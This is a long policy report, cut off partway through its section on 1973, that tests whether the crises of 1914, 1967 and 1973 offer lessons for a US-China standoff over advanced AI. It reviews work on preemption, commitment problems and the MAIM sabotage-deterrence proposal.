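# How far the crises of 1914, 1967 and 1973 apply to a standoff over AI

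## The three crises and what a standoff over AI would be

An AI standoff is a crisis in which one state threatens or considers action to stop another from developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Analysts who worry about one mostly have the United States and China in mind. They expect leaders to have to choose between acting while it can still make a difference and waiting, at the risk that the rival moves first. European governments faced this choice in the summer of 1914, and Israel's government faced it in June 1967 and October 1973.

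### Three crises

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb gunman killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and a month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilization on 30 July, which meant calling up, equipping and moving millions of men for war. Germany demanded that Russia stop, then mobilized and declared war on Russia on 1 August. France, Russia's ally, mobilized the same day. Germany planned to send most of its army west to beat France before the slower Russians were ready. Its mobilization therefore led almost directly to the invasion of Belgium on 4 August, which brought Britain into the war. Historians still argue over how much mobilization timetables caused this escalation and how much governments chose it.

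In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel called up its reserves, who made up most of its army, but could not keep them mobilized for long without crippling its economy. On the morning of 5 June Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's airfields and within hours destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. By 10 June Israel had defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt meant to attack.

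Before dawn on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Israel's leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked for permission to bomb Syria first. Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large call-up of reserves but refused the strike because Israel would need American help, and she feared that help would not come if Israel fired the first shot. The attack began at about two in the afternoon. Israel's army recovered after heavy early losses, but the war killed more than 2,500 of its soldiers.

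### Preemption, prevention and the advantage of going first

A state makes a preemptive strike because it believes the other side is about to attack. Israel justified its 1967 strike in these terms, and Elazar's 1973 proposal fits the definition. A preventive strike aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival seems likely soon. The usual example is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

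First-strike advantage is how much better a side fares in a war if it attacks first than if the enemy does. It was very large in 1967, when aircraft parked in rows were exposed to whichever side attacked first. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by attacking first, even when war looks likely. Missile submarines provided some crisis stability during the Cold War. Neither superpower could count on finding all of the other's submarines at sea, so even a successful surprise attack would have left the victim able to destroy the attacker.

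A big first-strike advantage does not by itself make striking sensible. *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006), a study for the American research organisation RAND, argues that the decision also depends on how certain a government is that the enemy will attack anyway. The less certain the attack, the less the advantage should count, because a first strike turns a possible war into an actual one. The study treats Israel's decision in 1967 as relatively easy, because the advantage was large and the threat seemed certain, and it calls such situations extremely rare. The United States faced a harder decision in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, because starting a war looked so much worse than the status quo that even slight doubt about an enemy attack was a reason to hold back.

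*Striking First* also separates two sources of doubt. A government may lack information about plans the enemy has already made, which is the main problem when a threat is imminent. Or the enemy may not yet know what it will do, a problem that grows as the threat moves further off. Spies can help uncover existing plans, but they can do much less to reveal what a rival might decide to do with an AI system that does not exist yet.

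### What a rival would be building

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developers first train a neural network, a huge mathematical function with adjustable numbers, on large parts of the internet until it has learned language and general knowledge. Then they give it harder and harder problems, which it learns to solve by trial and error. This computation, called a training run, takes weeks or months in a data centre, which is a building or campus of computers. The largest data centres both train frontier models and run them for users.

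Most of what goes into building advanced AI is physical and scarce. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists the constraints on the race, including the number of factories that can make the most advanced chips, the lithography machines inside those factories, electricity, and investment that could reach $9 trillion over five years. Nearly all the most sophisticated chips come from Taiwan. Ferguson counts only hundreds of elite engineers and data scientists, though building the data centres also takes a great many electricians. Algorithms, the methods and code that turn this equipment into a capable model, can by contrast be copied by anyone who gets hold of them.

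Governments already have some concrete reasons to fear a rival's lead in AI. Ferguson points to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. It linked several flaws in the Linux kernel, the software that runs most of the world's servers, in a way that would let an attacker go from ordinary user access to total control. Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to 18 months. Ferguson notes that for the first part of that time, the United States had such a tool and China did not.

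The larger fears concern future systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. An intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI, could shorten the time between the two. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In it, the political scientist Karl Mueller writes that enthusiasts expect AGI to give its owner military and cyber power that others cannot resist, defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate an adversary's politics. A state with all of these would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its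 will on all rivals.

The main argument for expecting conflict is that rivals could put little trust in a promise to use such a lead kindly. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney bases this argument on a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon. Suppose a strong state has an 80 percent chance of winning a war against a weak one. Both would do better if the weak state handed over about 80 percent of what they are fighting about, since both would avoid the losses of war. But the bargain fails if the strong state can come back next year for the rest. Fearon called this a commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its later strength. States ordinarily have some reason to keep a treaty, since breaking it could lose them trade and allies. But nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage, so its rivals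 might prefer to fight before it got one. Delaney thinks it more likely than not that a country would gain such an advantage if it alone had superintelligence.

Fearon himself is less worried. In his paper for Kreps and colleagues' collection, he argues that even AGI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly everything at once, using a plan it had never tested in real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right, a state that lost the race would suffer but would not be conquered. Mueller's reply, in effect, is that leaders act on what they believe, so the fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if such a strike would not work.

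Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Politicians with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Rendall et al. find it hard to imagine either power going to war over activity that looks harmless, but they do not rule it out. They think war is most likely if a rival's AI is visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

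### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for managing these fears is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja restated it for critics some months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

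Hendrycks and his co-authors start from the fears just described, that sole possession of superintelligence could mean domination and that no assurance from the possessor would comfort Russia or China. They add that the most likely route to superintelligence is fully automated AI research, during which people might also lose control of what they were making, so even allies would have reason to object. They also argue that AI projects are easy to disrupt, because data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of chips depends on a few fragile links. They predict that states that are both frightened and able to interfere will threaten to do so, and they recommend organising those threats.

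Hendrycks and Khoja describe an escalation ladder that runs from espionage to covert sabotage, then open cyberattack, and finally physical attacks on data centres. The lower rungs are meant partly as warnings, since a state that suffers a small disruption learns that its rival is alarmed and may go further. They also want governments to discuss red lines (stated limits whose crossing should trigger a response), accept inspection of data centres, and avoid fortifying them in ways that would look like preparation for a rush to dominance. Their proposed red line is a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human involvement.

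Critics have challenged most of this. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts the scheme as a whole. Others doubt that anyone could set a usable red line, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether states could see a rival's progress well enough. A government that does not expect superintelligence also has little reason to threaten anyone over it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence.

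The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first blow. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say the two are less alike than the name suggests. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of action before a rival finishes its project. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and argue that it can therefore work even if the victim never learns who did the damage. They also say it needs to hold only for some years, until states can build something sturdier.

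Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption. By the definitions above, most of it would be prevention, because the rival is training a model and has no attack under way. They would answer that a bid for total dominance is itself an imminent threat, so sabotage is self-defence. The distinction matters because, under the traditional legal standard that *Striking First* describes, a state may strike first only if it is certain or nearly certain that an enemy attack is imminent, and preventive attacks fail that test.

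Unlike a nuclear power with safe submarines, which can wait because it will still be able to retaliate tomorrow, a state relying on sabotage cannot wait indefinitely. Once its rival has superintelligence, it can no longer credibly threaten to prevent it. MAIM therefore has a deadline, possibly one that nobody can see, and that deadline is the reason to compare it with 1914 and 1967.

### Who compares AI with what

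Most writers compare the AI rivalry to the Cold War instead. American politicians of both parties do too, and He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, review the academic and policy writing on the theme and collect ways of challenging it. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, compares the present uncertainty about AI with the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other and stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on what later stabilized the nuclear rivalry and propose making the AI industry resilient enough that an attacker would gain little.

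Ferguson likens the present to the four years after August 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and he fears that China may now be considering "getting its retaliation in first". He thinks the most obvious move would be for China to take control of the Taiwan Strait and the island's chip industry, rather than attack a data centre. It could perhaps do this just by claiming the right to collect customs duties there and daring the United States to object.

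Writers often compare the rivalry between China and America to 1914, but they rarely make the comparison for AI. Nye (2021), in *Sleepwalking to War with China*, uses the outbreak of the First World War as a warning about the rivalry in general. The historian Odd Arne Westad does much the same in his book *The Coming Storm*, according to a review, Kritik Bakis' *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?*. Only Roberts, writing on a personal blog, discusses the mechanics of mobilisation, using the railway timetables by which the continental powers planned to move millions of men to their frontiers to help explain why AI might end in disaster.

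Hardly anyone has published a comparison of an AI standoff with the crisis of 1967 or 1973. The nearest thing to a link is a footnote in Mueller's 2025 paper on attacks against AI development. It cites the RAND study he co-wrote, which discusses Israel's choice in 1967, but only for the definition of preventive war. For precedents, Mueller relies mainly on past action against states that were developing nuclear weapons. That is a reasonable choice if an attack on AI would be preventive, but it leaves open whether the hurry of 1967 or the restraint of 1973 offers any lessons.

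### How to test a historical analogy

In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials used history when they decided to fight in Vietnam. Many of them had Korea in mind, where the United States had stopped a communist invasion. George Ball, a senior State Department official, pointed out in a 1964 memo that South Korea had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had no stable government and no front line. Officials continued to use the Korean comparison anyway. Khong concluded that policymakers tend to choose analogies for superficial similarities and then keep them despite contrary evidence.

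Richard Neustadt and Ernest May had offered a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They told officials to list what they knew, what was unclear and what they were presuming, and then the likenesses and differences between the old case and the new one. One of their cases was the swine flu scare of 1976, when the American government vaccinated some 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, partly because of memories of the deadly influenza of 1918.

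To judge which similarities between a past crisis and an AI standoff matter, we need to identify what caused the outcome of the past crisis and ask whether that cause is present in the new case. If Egypt had kept its aircraft dispersed in concrete shelters in 1967, Israel's leaders would have been just as frightened, but a surprise air raid would have gained them far less. Anyone applying 1967 to an AI standoff therefore has to show what striking first would gain, not only that leaders would be afraid. For 1914, the candidate cause is the disadvantage of mobilizing later than the enemy, and if historians reject that explanation, the lesson fails whether or not an AI standoff would be similar. In 1973 the cause favoured restraint, since Meir held back from striking first to keep American support. A state thinking of attacking data centres may or may not depend on a partner in the same way.

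Four proposed differences make the comparison doubtful. Armies mobilize within days or weeks on a government's order, while companies build up AI over years for paying customers, and no clear moment separates peacetime work from preparation for conflict. Army divisions on a frontier are hard to hide, but much of a rival's progress in AI is in code and unreleased models. Israel's first strike in 1967 went far toward deciding the war, whereas wrecking a data centre would win no battle and would leave the rival's armed forces, including any nuclear weapons, ready to retaliate. Finally, the targets would be buildings, computers and power supplies that civilians also depend on, rather than an army or an air force.

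## What historians have found about mobilization in 1914

In peacetime, the continental armies of 1914 kept only part of their men in uniform, and many of those who would fight were reservists living as civilians. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, notes that an army could multiply its strength in two weeks by calling them up. Historians dispute whether mobilization pulled governments into a war they would otherwise have avoided.

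### From mobilization to invasion

Armies moved by rail, and general staffs spent years planning which train would carry which unit over which line. A last-minute change risked separating men from their guns. A government that mobilized late would face a stronger enemy for some days, so each government watched its neighbours for signs of mobilization.

France and Russia together would outnumber Germany, but Russia would be slower to assemble its army because it had to move its men over long distances on a sparse railway network. Germany's Schlieffen Plan, named after a former chief of its General Staff, relied on that delay to beat France first. Some in Berlin expected to need four weeks in the west, with only a small force holding the east, before the army could turn on Russia. Any head start for Russia would leave Germany less time to defeat France.

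The route ran past Liège, a Belgian city ringed with forts, where the Germans needed the railway tunnels and bridges intact. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff in 1914, thought they could capture these intact only by surprise, before the Belgians could fortify the ground between the forts. Under the plan, special units would enter Belgium immediately after the order to mobilize, long before the rest of the army was ready. Russia or France could mobilize and then wait at the frontier, but Germany could not wait without giving up its plan. The planners kept the Liège attack so secret that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know about it. Van Evera thinks even the emperor may not have known.

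Russia secretly began preliminary military measures on the night of 25 July, and German intelligence had worked this out by the afternoon of the 27th. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. On 29 July Russia ordered a partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary only. Its generals objected that they had no plan for one and that improvising would wreck the timetable for a full mobilization. Russia ordered full mobilization at six in the evening on 30 July.

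Rumours of Russia's mobilization order reached Berlin on the night of 30 July, and confirmation came at 11:45 the next morning. At one o'clock, about 20 hours after the Russian order, Germany ordered preliminary measures. It ordered full mobilization on 1 August and entered Luxembourg the same day. It declared war on France on 3 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August, three days after its mobilization order and five days after Russia's. The main German advance through Belgium began only two weeks later, and Liège fell just in time for it.

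### Timetables and the cult of the offensive

One reading of the 1914 mobilizations takes its name from A. J. P. Taylor's *War by Timetable* (1969). Taylor argued that a flaw in the great powers' war plans made general war unavoidable once something set it off. Barbara Tuchman had written in *The Guns of August* (1962) that leaders tried to step back at the last moment, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Tuchman's reading mistaken but valuable in the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy had the book in mind and it evidently made him more careful.

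Timetables only partly explain why Europeans cared so much about being two days late. If trenches and machine guns can stop an attacker, a neighbour's head start should gain it only a few miles of ground. Van Evera argues that Europeans feared delay because of a "cult of the offensive", the mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short and decisive. Rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had all strengthened the defender, as the American Civil War and the Boer War had already shown.

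Some of the reasoning was strange. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, argued that better guns helped the attacker. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000. If everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and if everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. But the ratio is still two to one, and the calculation ignores the protection that trenches gave defenders. Jack Snyder, a political scientist writing on the subject at the same time as Van Evera, found similar biases in French, German and Russian war planning.

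People who believed this expected a small lead in numbers to bring large conquests. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed after Germany began to prepare. Van Evera thinks leaders who understood the strength of the defence could have let a rival mobilize first. If Germany's plan had been more limited, the war might even have stayed in eastern Europe.

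James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems underlies much of the worry about AI, tested the more general theory that offensive advantages cause war. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, he examined European wars and found "decidedly mixed" support for it.

Sagan (1986), in *1914 Revisited*, objected that the powers had a sound political reason for offensive plans because they had allies to protect. If Russia had stayed behind its own frontier, Germany could have thrown nearly everything at France. If Germany had only defended itself, Russia could have crushed Austria-Hungary. Even a general who fully understood the machine gun might therefore have had to plan an attack. Some of Van Evera's own evidence fits this argument. During the crisis, a French writer warned that every Serbian soldier killed would free a Prussian soldier to fight France.

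Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, rejects both mobilization timetables and the cult of the offensive as explanations for the war. He argues from newly available evidence that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, that they expected it to be long and bloody, and that fear of their enemies moving first was not why they attacked. Snyder replied in the same journal the next year (Snyder and Lieber 2008, *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*).

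Lieber has good support on how long German leaders expected the war to last. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's essay in *New Light on 1914*, a debate over the war's origins (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), collects the evidence of German pessimism. Moltke predicted in 1905 that even a war against France alone would be long and exhausting. Studies within the General Staff concluded that the army could not surround and destroy the French as the Schlieffen Plan required. Van Evera quotes many confident Germans, including a general who expected to defeat France in two weeks, but Moltke, who was in charge of the army, did not share their confidence.

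But pessimism about the war does not show that Germany wanted to dominate Europe. Trachtenberg concludes from much of the same evidence that German policy had become more defensive by 1914. In the Cambridge Blog discussion *Beginning the Great War* (2014), the historian John Röhl maintains that German leaders carried out a plan for war.

### Did leaders lose control?

On 30 July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, told the Prussian ministers that all the governments were peaceable but that control had been lost and the stone had started rolling. He may not have believed this.

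Trachtenberg doubts it, because governments knew how dangerous their military measures were. Russia hid its early preparations, which would have made no sense if it had thought them harmless. It wanted to prepare as much as possible before Germany reacted, so that the Schlieffen Plan would fail. On 30 July, France advised Russia to say it was slowing its preparations while continuing them. The day before, Germany had told Russia that it would mobilize in response to even a partial Russian mobilization.

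Trachtenberg describes the crisis as a contest in taking risks, an idea he borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling. Each side made war more likely to persuade the other to back down. This partly worked. Until 29 July Germany assumed Russia was bluffing. Then Bethmann learned of Russia's partial mobilization, and at three the next morning he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, also began pressing for serious terms. On 31 July Grey was prepared to abandon France and Russia if they refused a reasonable German proposal, but by then Russia had ordered general mobilization.

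Trachtenberg accepts that mobilization cut short a negotiation that might have succeeded. But he argues, against Tuchman, that mobilization had also started the negotiation, since nobody had shown much interest in a compromise until war looked likely. He thinks the crisis could easily have ended differently.

Leaders understood the danger of mobilization better than they understood how it worked. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently believed that a general mobilization could stay secret, until the German ambassador arrived at the ministry with one of the red posters announcing it. Bethmann did not know about the plan to attack Liège. Generals in both countries also seem to have exaggerated how hard it would be to change their plans. Lebow (2014), in *What can International Relations Theory learn from the origins of World War I?*, finds that leaders tended to exaggerate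 the constraints on themselves, so Bethmann may have overstated his loss of control when he said the stone had started rolling.

### Fear of being days late and fear of 1917

German leaders feared that Russia and France would be ready for war a few days too early, and that Russia would be too strong by about 1917. These fears called for different remedies. Acting on the first is preemptive, and acting on the second is preventive.

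There is good evidence that officials in 1914 thought a few days mattered. On 28 July Moltke wrote that Germany's military situation was getting worse from day to day, and on 30 July he told Austria-Hungary that every hour counted. Van Evera finds that officials generally thought a lead of one to three days was significant. Governments noticed signs of most secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response in one or two days, so moving first could gain at most two to four days, which was still enough to be tempting. Russia, France and Germany tried to hide four of the five steps that Van Evera considers most important.

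Yet the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, said that Germany could mobilize two or three days after Russia and still finish first. Germany let Russia mobilize first, partly so that Russia would get the blame. Van Evera himself concludes only that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure". He also counts an attack meant to forestall a mobilization as preemptive. Under the narrower definition used in this report, the German attack on Liège was not preemptive, because nobody expected Belgium to attack Germany.

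The fear of Russia's strength by 1917 appears earlier and more often. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent over four years and was building railways towards the German frontier. Bethmann wondered whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years. On 18 July the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that he did not want a preventive war but that Germany should not shirk one if it came. In 1918 Bethmann admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", because the generals had said that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later. Jarausch, in *The Illusion of Limited War*, calls Bethmann's policy a calculated risk driven by this fear.

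Some historians, including Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte, deny that Bethmann thought in terms of preventive war. Trachtenberg accepts that he did but finds the same thinking elsewhere. A senior French general wrote on 30 July that France would never find a better occasion. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, who answer Trachtenberg in the same collection, think the similarity is superficial. Copeland argues that France and Russia mobilized because they expected war within days, while Germany preferred a continental war to peace because it feared decline.

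The evidence for the preventive motive seems stronger. If every army in Europe had needed twice as long to mobilize, leaders would have had more time to negotiate, but Russia would still have been on course to outgrow Germany by 1917. The two fears also reinforced each other. Trachtenberg points out that a rival's preparations reveal how hostile it is, and a government that sees such hostility may decide to fight before the rival gets stronger. Data centres take far longer to build than armies took to mobilize, so Germany's fear of Russia's growth looks like the closer parallel to fears about AI.

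### What the documents can show

The documents are very good evidence for some facts, such as when Russia sent its orders and when Berlin found out, but much weaker evidence for motives. Van Evera acknowledges that he has to infer motives from beliefs and circumstances because direct testimony is patchy.

Much of the testimony is also self-serving. Keiger's *Thinking the Causes of World War I* describes how governments selected and cut the diplomatic papers they published to justify themselves. Mombauer's *Moltke and the origins of the First World War* shows that Schlieffen's admirers distorted Moltke's role after the war. Historians can also misread genuine documents. Fritz Fischer, the German historian who blamed the war mainly on Germany, cited a December 1912 memorandum as proof that Bethmann wanted to prepare the public for a great war. Trachtenberg checked the memorandum and found that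 Bethmann had insisted the public learn nothing of the military's preparations.

Even an honest document may fit several explanations. In his lecture notes *Origins of World War I, Part II*, Van Evera says that evidence strongly supports a theory when only that theory predicts it. Moltke's complaint about each passing day is weak evidence by this standard, because a general who feared a Russian attack would have made it, and so would one who was impatient to start a war.

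In 1914 the railways, offensive plans, exposed allies and Russian growth were all present at once, so historians cannot tell from the archives whether war would have come if any one of them had been absent. Comparison with 1912 helps a little. That year Austria-Hungary secretly mobilized troops in Galicia, on the Russian border, and no general war followed, so mobilization near a frightened rival was not enough by itself to cause one. Estimating how often fear of an imminent attack starts wars requires data from many wars.

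### Lessons that another case could test

1. Governments feel pressure to move first when they think a rival could gain a decisive lead before they can detect and answer its move. To test this, compare the lead they fear with the time they need to respond.
2. Preparation leads quickly to war when one side's plan requires an attack before its preparations are complete. The lesson does not apply where every side can prepare fully and then wait.
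3. A state that expects a rival to overtake it permanently will take greater risks now, even if it expects no attack soon. Its leaders should be talking about the coming decline before the crisis begins, and should become more cautious if the forecast improves.
4. States with exposed allies adopt offensive plans even when defence is strong. A state with no ally to rescue should find it easier to hold back.
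5. Military measures meant to show resolve can bring a rival to the table and also convince it that war is coming. If so, its offers should improve and its own preparations should speed up after the same step.
6. A crisis is more dangerous when the people who order a measure do not know what it will set in motion. The test is whether the political leaders had seen the operational plans, as Bethmann had not seen the plan for Liège.

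## What historians have found about striking first in 1967 and holding back in 1973

Israel struck first in 1967, when an Egyptian attack was doubtful. In 1973 it held back, although its best-placed spy had put the chance of an attack at 99 percent. A government that weighed only the likelihood of an enemy attack would have done the reverse. Israel's decisions differed mostly because of how much a strike could destroy and how the United States would react.

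### Why a first strike paid in 1967

Israel was 12 kilometres wide in places, and Arab artillery could reach all but one of its air bases (Kurtulus, *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, 2007). Because Israel was so exposed and relied on reservists, its doctrine, as *Striking First* describes it, was to attack early, fight on the enemy's land and finish before foreign pressure or economic strain forced it to stop.

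Israel ordered a partial mobilization on 16 May 1967 and a full one on 19 May. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol then held the army back for more than two weeks while he sought American help in reopening the Straits of Tiran. The wait hurt morale and the economy, but it gave the army ample time to prepare. The air force already had a detailed plan, called Focus, for destroying Egypt's aircraft on the ground. Eshkol was reluctant to fight, but he accepted the plan's logic. He thought the first five minutes of a war would be decisive and that the question was "who will attack the other's airfields first".

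Israeli pilots took off for Egypt at about 8:45 local time on 5 June, four or five hours after dawn. Some flew out over the Mediterranean and turned back to approach from the northwest at perhaps 150 feet, through gaps in Egypt's radar coverage. They generally disabled runways and radars first, then made several more passes to shoot up the stranded aircraft. The CIA's *Analysis of Israeli Destruction of Arab Air Forces* credits good intelligence, flying and gunnery, and dismisses rumours of secret weapons. Egypt had also made the attack easier by leaving some of its aircraft wingtip to wingtip in the open, even after three weeks of crisis.

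The first wave destroyed 189 Egyptian aircraft and the second 107 more, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, an online encyclopedia. According to Kurtulus, three waves destroyed 304 of Egypt's 419 warplanes on the ground. Jordan lost its whole air force, and Syria lost half of its own. By nightfall Israel controlled the air over the war zone.

Israel would probably have won without striking first, but American estimates suggest it would have taken a day or two longer and lost many more aircraft and men. In May the CIA's *Military Capabilities of Israel and the Arab States* estimated that Israel could control the air over the Sinai in 24 hours if it attacked first. If Egypt attacked first, Israel would need two or three days and might lose up to half its air force. Ginsburgh (1967), in *Who Would Win a War?*, a memo to President Johnson's national security adviser, thought a loss of a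 quarter to a third more likely. American analysts also expected Israel to drive the Egyptians west of the Suez Canal in seven to nine days. Israelis were gloomier. According to a memorandum to Johnson from the CIA (1967), the intelligence chief Meir Amit forecast a victory in three to four weeks with about 4,000 military losses.

Egypt also had more to fear from a surprise attack than Israel did. In 1956 British and French aircraft had destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground. Kurtulus points out that Israel learned from this and began building concrete shelters for all its fighters, while Egypt apparently did nothing. Shortly before the war, Israel's chief military spokesman doubted that Egyptian aircraft could get through Israel's defences at all, though the CIA's estimate of heavy losses suggests that American analysts thought Israel's aircraft were less safe than he did.

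The military gain did not last long. By October 1968, 16 months after the war, Soviet deliveries had left Egypt's forces better equipped than they had been when the war began, according to *Striking First*. France stopped selling arms to Israel, leaving Israel dependent on the United States.

### Was Egypt about to attack?

The 1967 crisis grew out of a false Soviet report to Egypt on 13 May that Israel had massed 10 to 12 brigades to invade Syria. President Gamal Abdel Nasser sent his chief of staff to Syria to check. The general found no sign of a buildup, but by the time he reported back, Egyptian troops were already moving into the Sinai. Israeli officials had helped make the report believable. On 11 May, according to Siman-Tov and Even (2018), the head of Israeli military intelligence told journalists that if attacks from Syria continued, Israel would take limited action to topple the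 Syrian regime or to make Egypt restrain it.

When Israel's cabinet voted for war on 4 June 1967, it declared that Egypt, Syria and Jordan had deployed their armies for an attack that threatened Israel's existence. On 26 May, Secretary of State Dean Rusk had told President Johnson of an Israeli warning of imminent attack and said that American intelligence did not confirm it. American analysts counted about 50,000 Egyptian troops in the Sinai, half the Israeli figure, and judged their positions defensive, according to the History News Network.

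The main evidence on the other side comes from the historian Michael Oren, whose *Six Days of War* says Egypt planned to attack in late May but Nasser cancelled the plan. A defender of this account says in the History News Network that Johnson told Moscow of Israel's suspicions, and Moscow told Nasser to stop. Kurtulus objects that no other account in the literature mentions an Egyptian decision to attack. He also cites the historian Roland Popp, who finds that Oren's version differs from earlier research and from what some witnesses remembered. Even if Oren is right, Nasser had dropped the plan by the end of May, before Israel struck on 5 June.

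Kurtulus argues that a strike can count as preemptive only if three conditions hold: there is an acute crisis with both armies on high alert, the two sides have roughly equal offensive strength, and both have offensive weapons that a surprise attack could destroy. In 1967 the forces were roughly equal and on alert, but Kurtulus thinks the crisis had eased. Egypt's build-up had practically stopped, its strongest armoured division was in defensive positions, and its vice-president was due in Washington on 7 June. Israel's aircraft were also not vulnerable to a surprise attack.

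Parts of this argument are weak. Israel itself created some of the calm, as Kurtulus acknowledges. It sent 30,000 reservists home, and on 3 June the new defence minister, Moshe Dayan, told the press that diplomacy must have a chance. The condition about vulnerable weapons also seems too strict, because a state with well-protected aircraft might still strike to save its cities or its army.

Kurtulus has better evidence in how Israel reached its decision. During the crisis the government prepared to seize the Gaza Strip as a bargaining chip for reopening the Straits, which was an odd plan if its leaders expected a full-scale invasion. Ministers also disagreed for weeks about whether to fight. That changed in early June, partly because Dayan, who favoured war, joined the government, and partly because the United States had moved from opposing war to something like acquiescence. Neither development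 had much to do with Egypt's readiness to attack.

Many Israeli officials feared a slower danger, that Israel's enemies would lose their fear of it if Egypt kept the Straits closed and its army in the Sinai. Two days before the war, the CIA's *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis* (1967) described a rapidly growing belief in Israel that time was running out. Those who held this belief thought Israel would eventually suffer a fatal defeat unless it struck very soon or obtained absolutely firm Western guarantees. Some Israelis also feared a preventive strike by Egypt on the reactor at Dimona, where Israel was secretly working on nuclear weapons. Nasser had threatened war if Israel built a bomb, and Egyptian aircraft had photographed the site.

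Karsh (2017), in *The Six-Day War*, argues that the war was inevitable because the Arab states totally rejected a Jewish state. He disputes the common view that it was an accident neither side wanted. His argument gives a reason to expect war at some point, and so perhaps to fight early, but it does not show that an attack was coming in June.

On the evidence so far, Egypt was probably not about to attack on 5 June 1967. Even *Striking First*, which treats 1967 as a clear case of preemption, quotes a historian who says Nasser "neither wanted nor planned to go to war". Whether Israel's strike was preemptive depends on what its leaders believed, and they did not all believe the same thing. Kurtulus thought the cabinet's minutes, still secret in 2007, might settle this.

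### How Israel misread the build-up of 1973

By 1973 Israel held the Sinai, and its army faced Egypt's across the Suez Canal. Israeli military planners assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft that could hit Israel's home front, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis came to call this "the conception". The planners also assumed that Israel's strength deterred both countries, as Shai explains in *Golda Meir* (2020). The conception was a reasonable lesson to draw from 1967. Egypt could not bomb deep inside Israel, and it "would not start a war it could not win", in a phrase that Shalom (2024) quotes.

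But Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, did not need to win, because Egypt had learned from earlier fighting along the canal that even a military failure could bring in the superpowers and produce political results. In 1973 it planned to cross the canal, take a strip about ten kilometres wide and then decide whether to go further. It could do that under cover of anti-aircraft missiles, without the bombers that Israeli intelligence was waiting for.

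Sadat had also threatened war several times without starting one. He called 1971 the year of decision but let it pass without attacking. In July 1972 he expelled some 15,000 Soviet advisers, which outsiders took to mean he had given up on war. Late that year Israel received a report that he had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. According to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Prime Minister Meir called her advisers together, and Dayan predicted local shooting incidents on the canal early in 1973.

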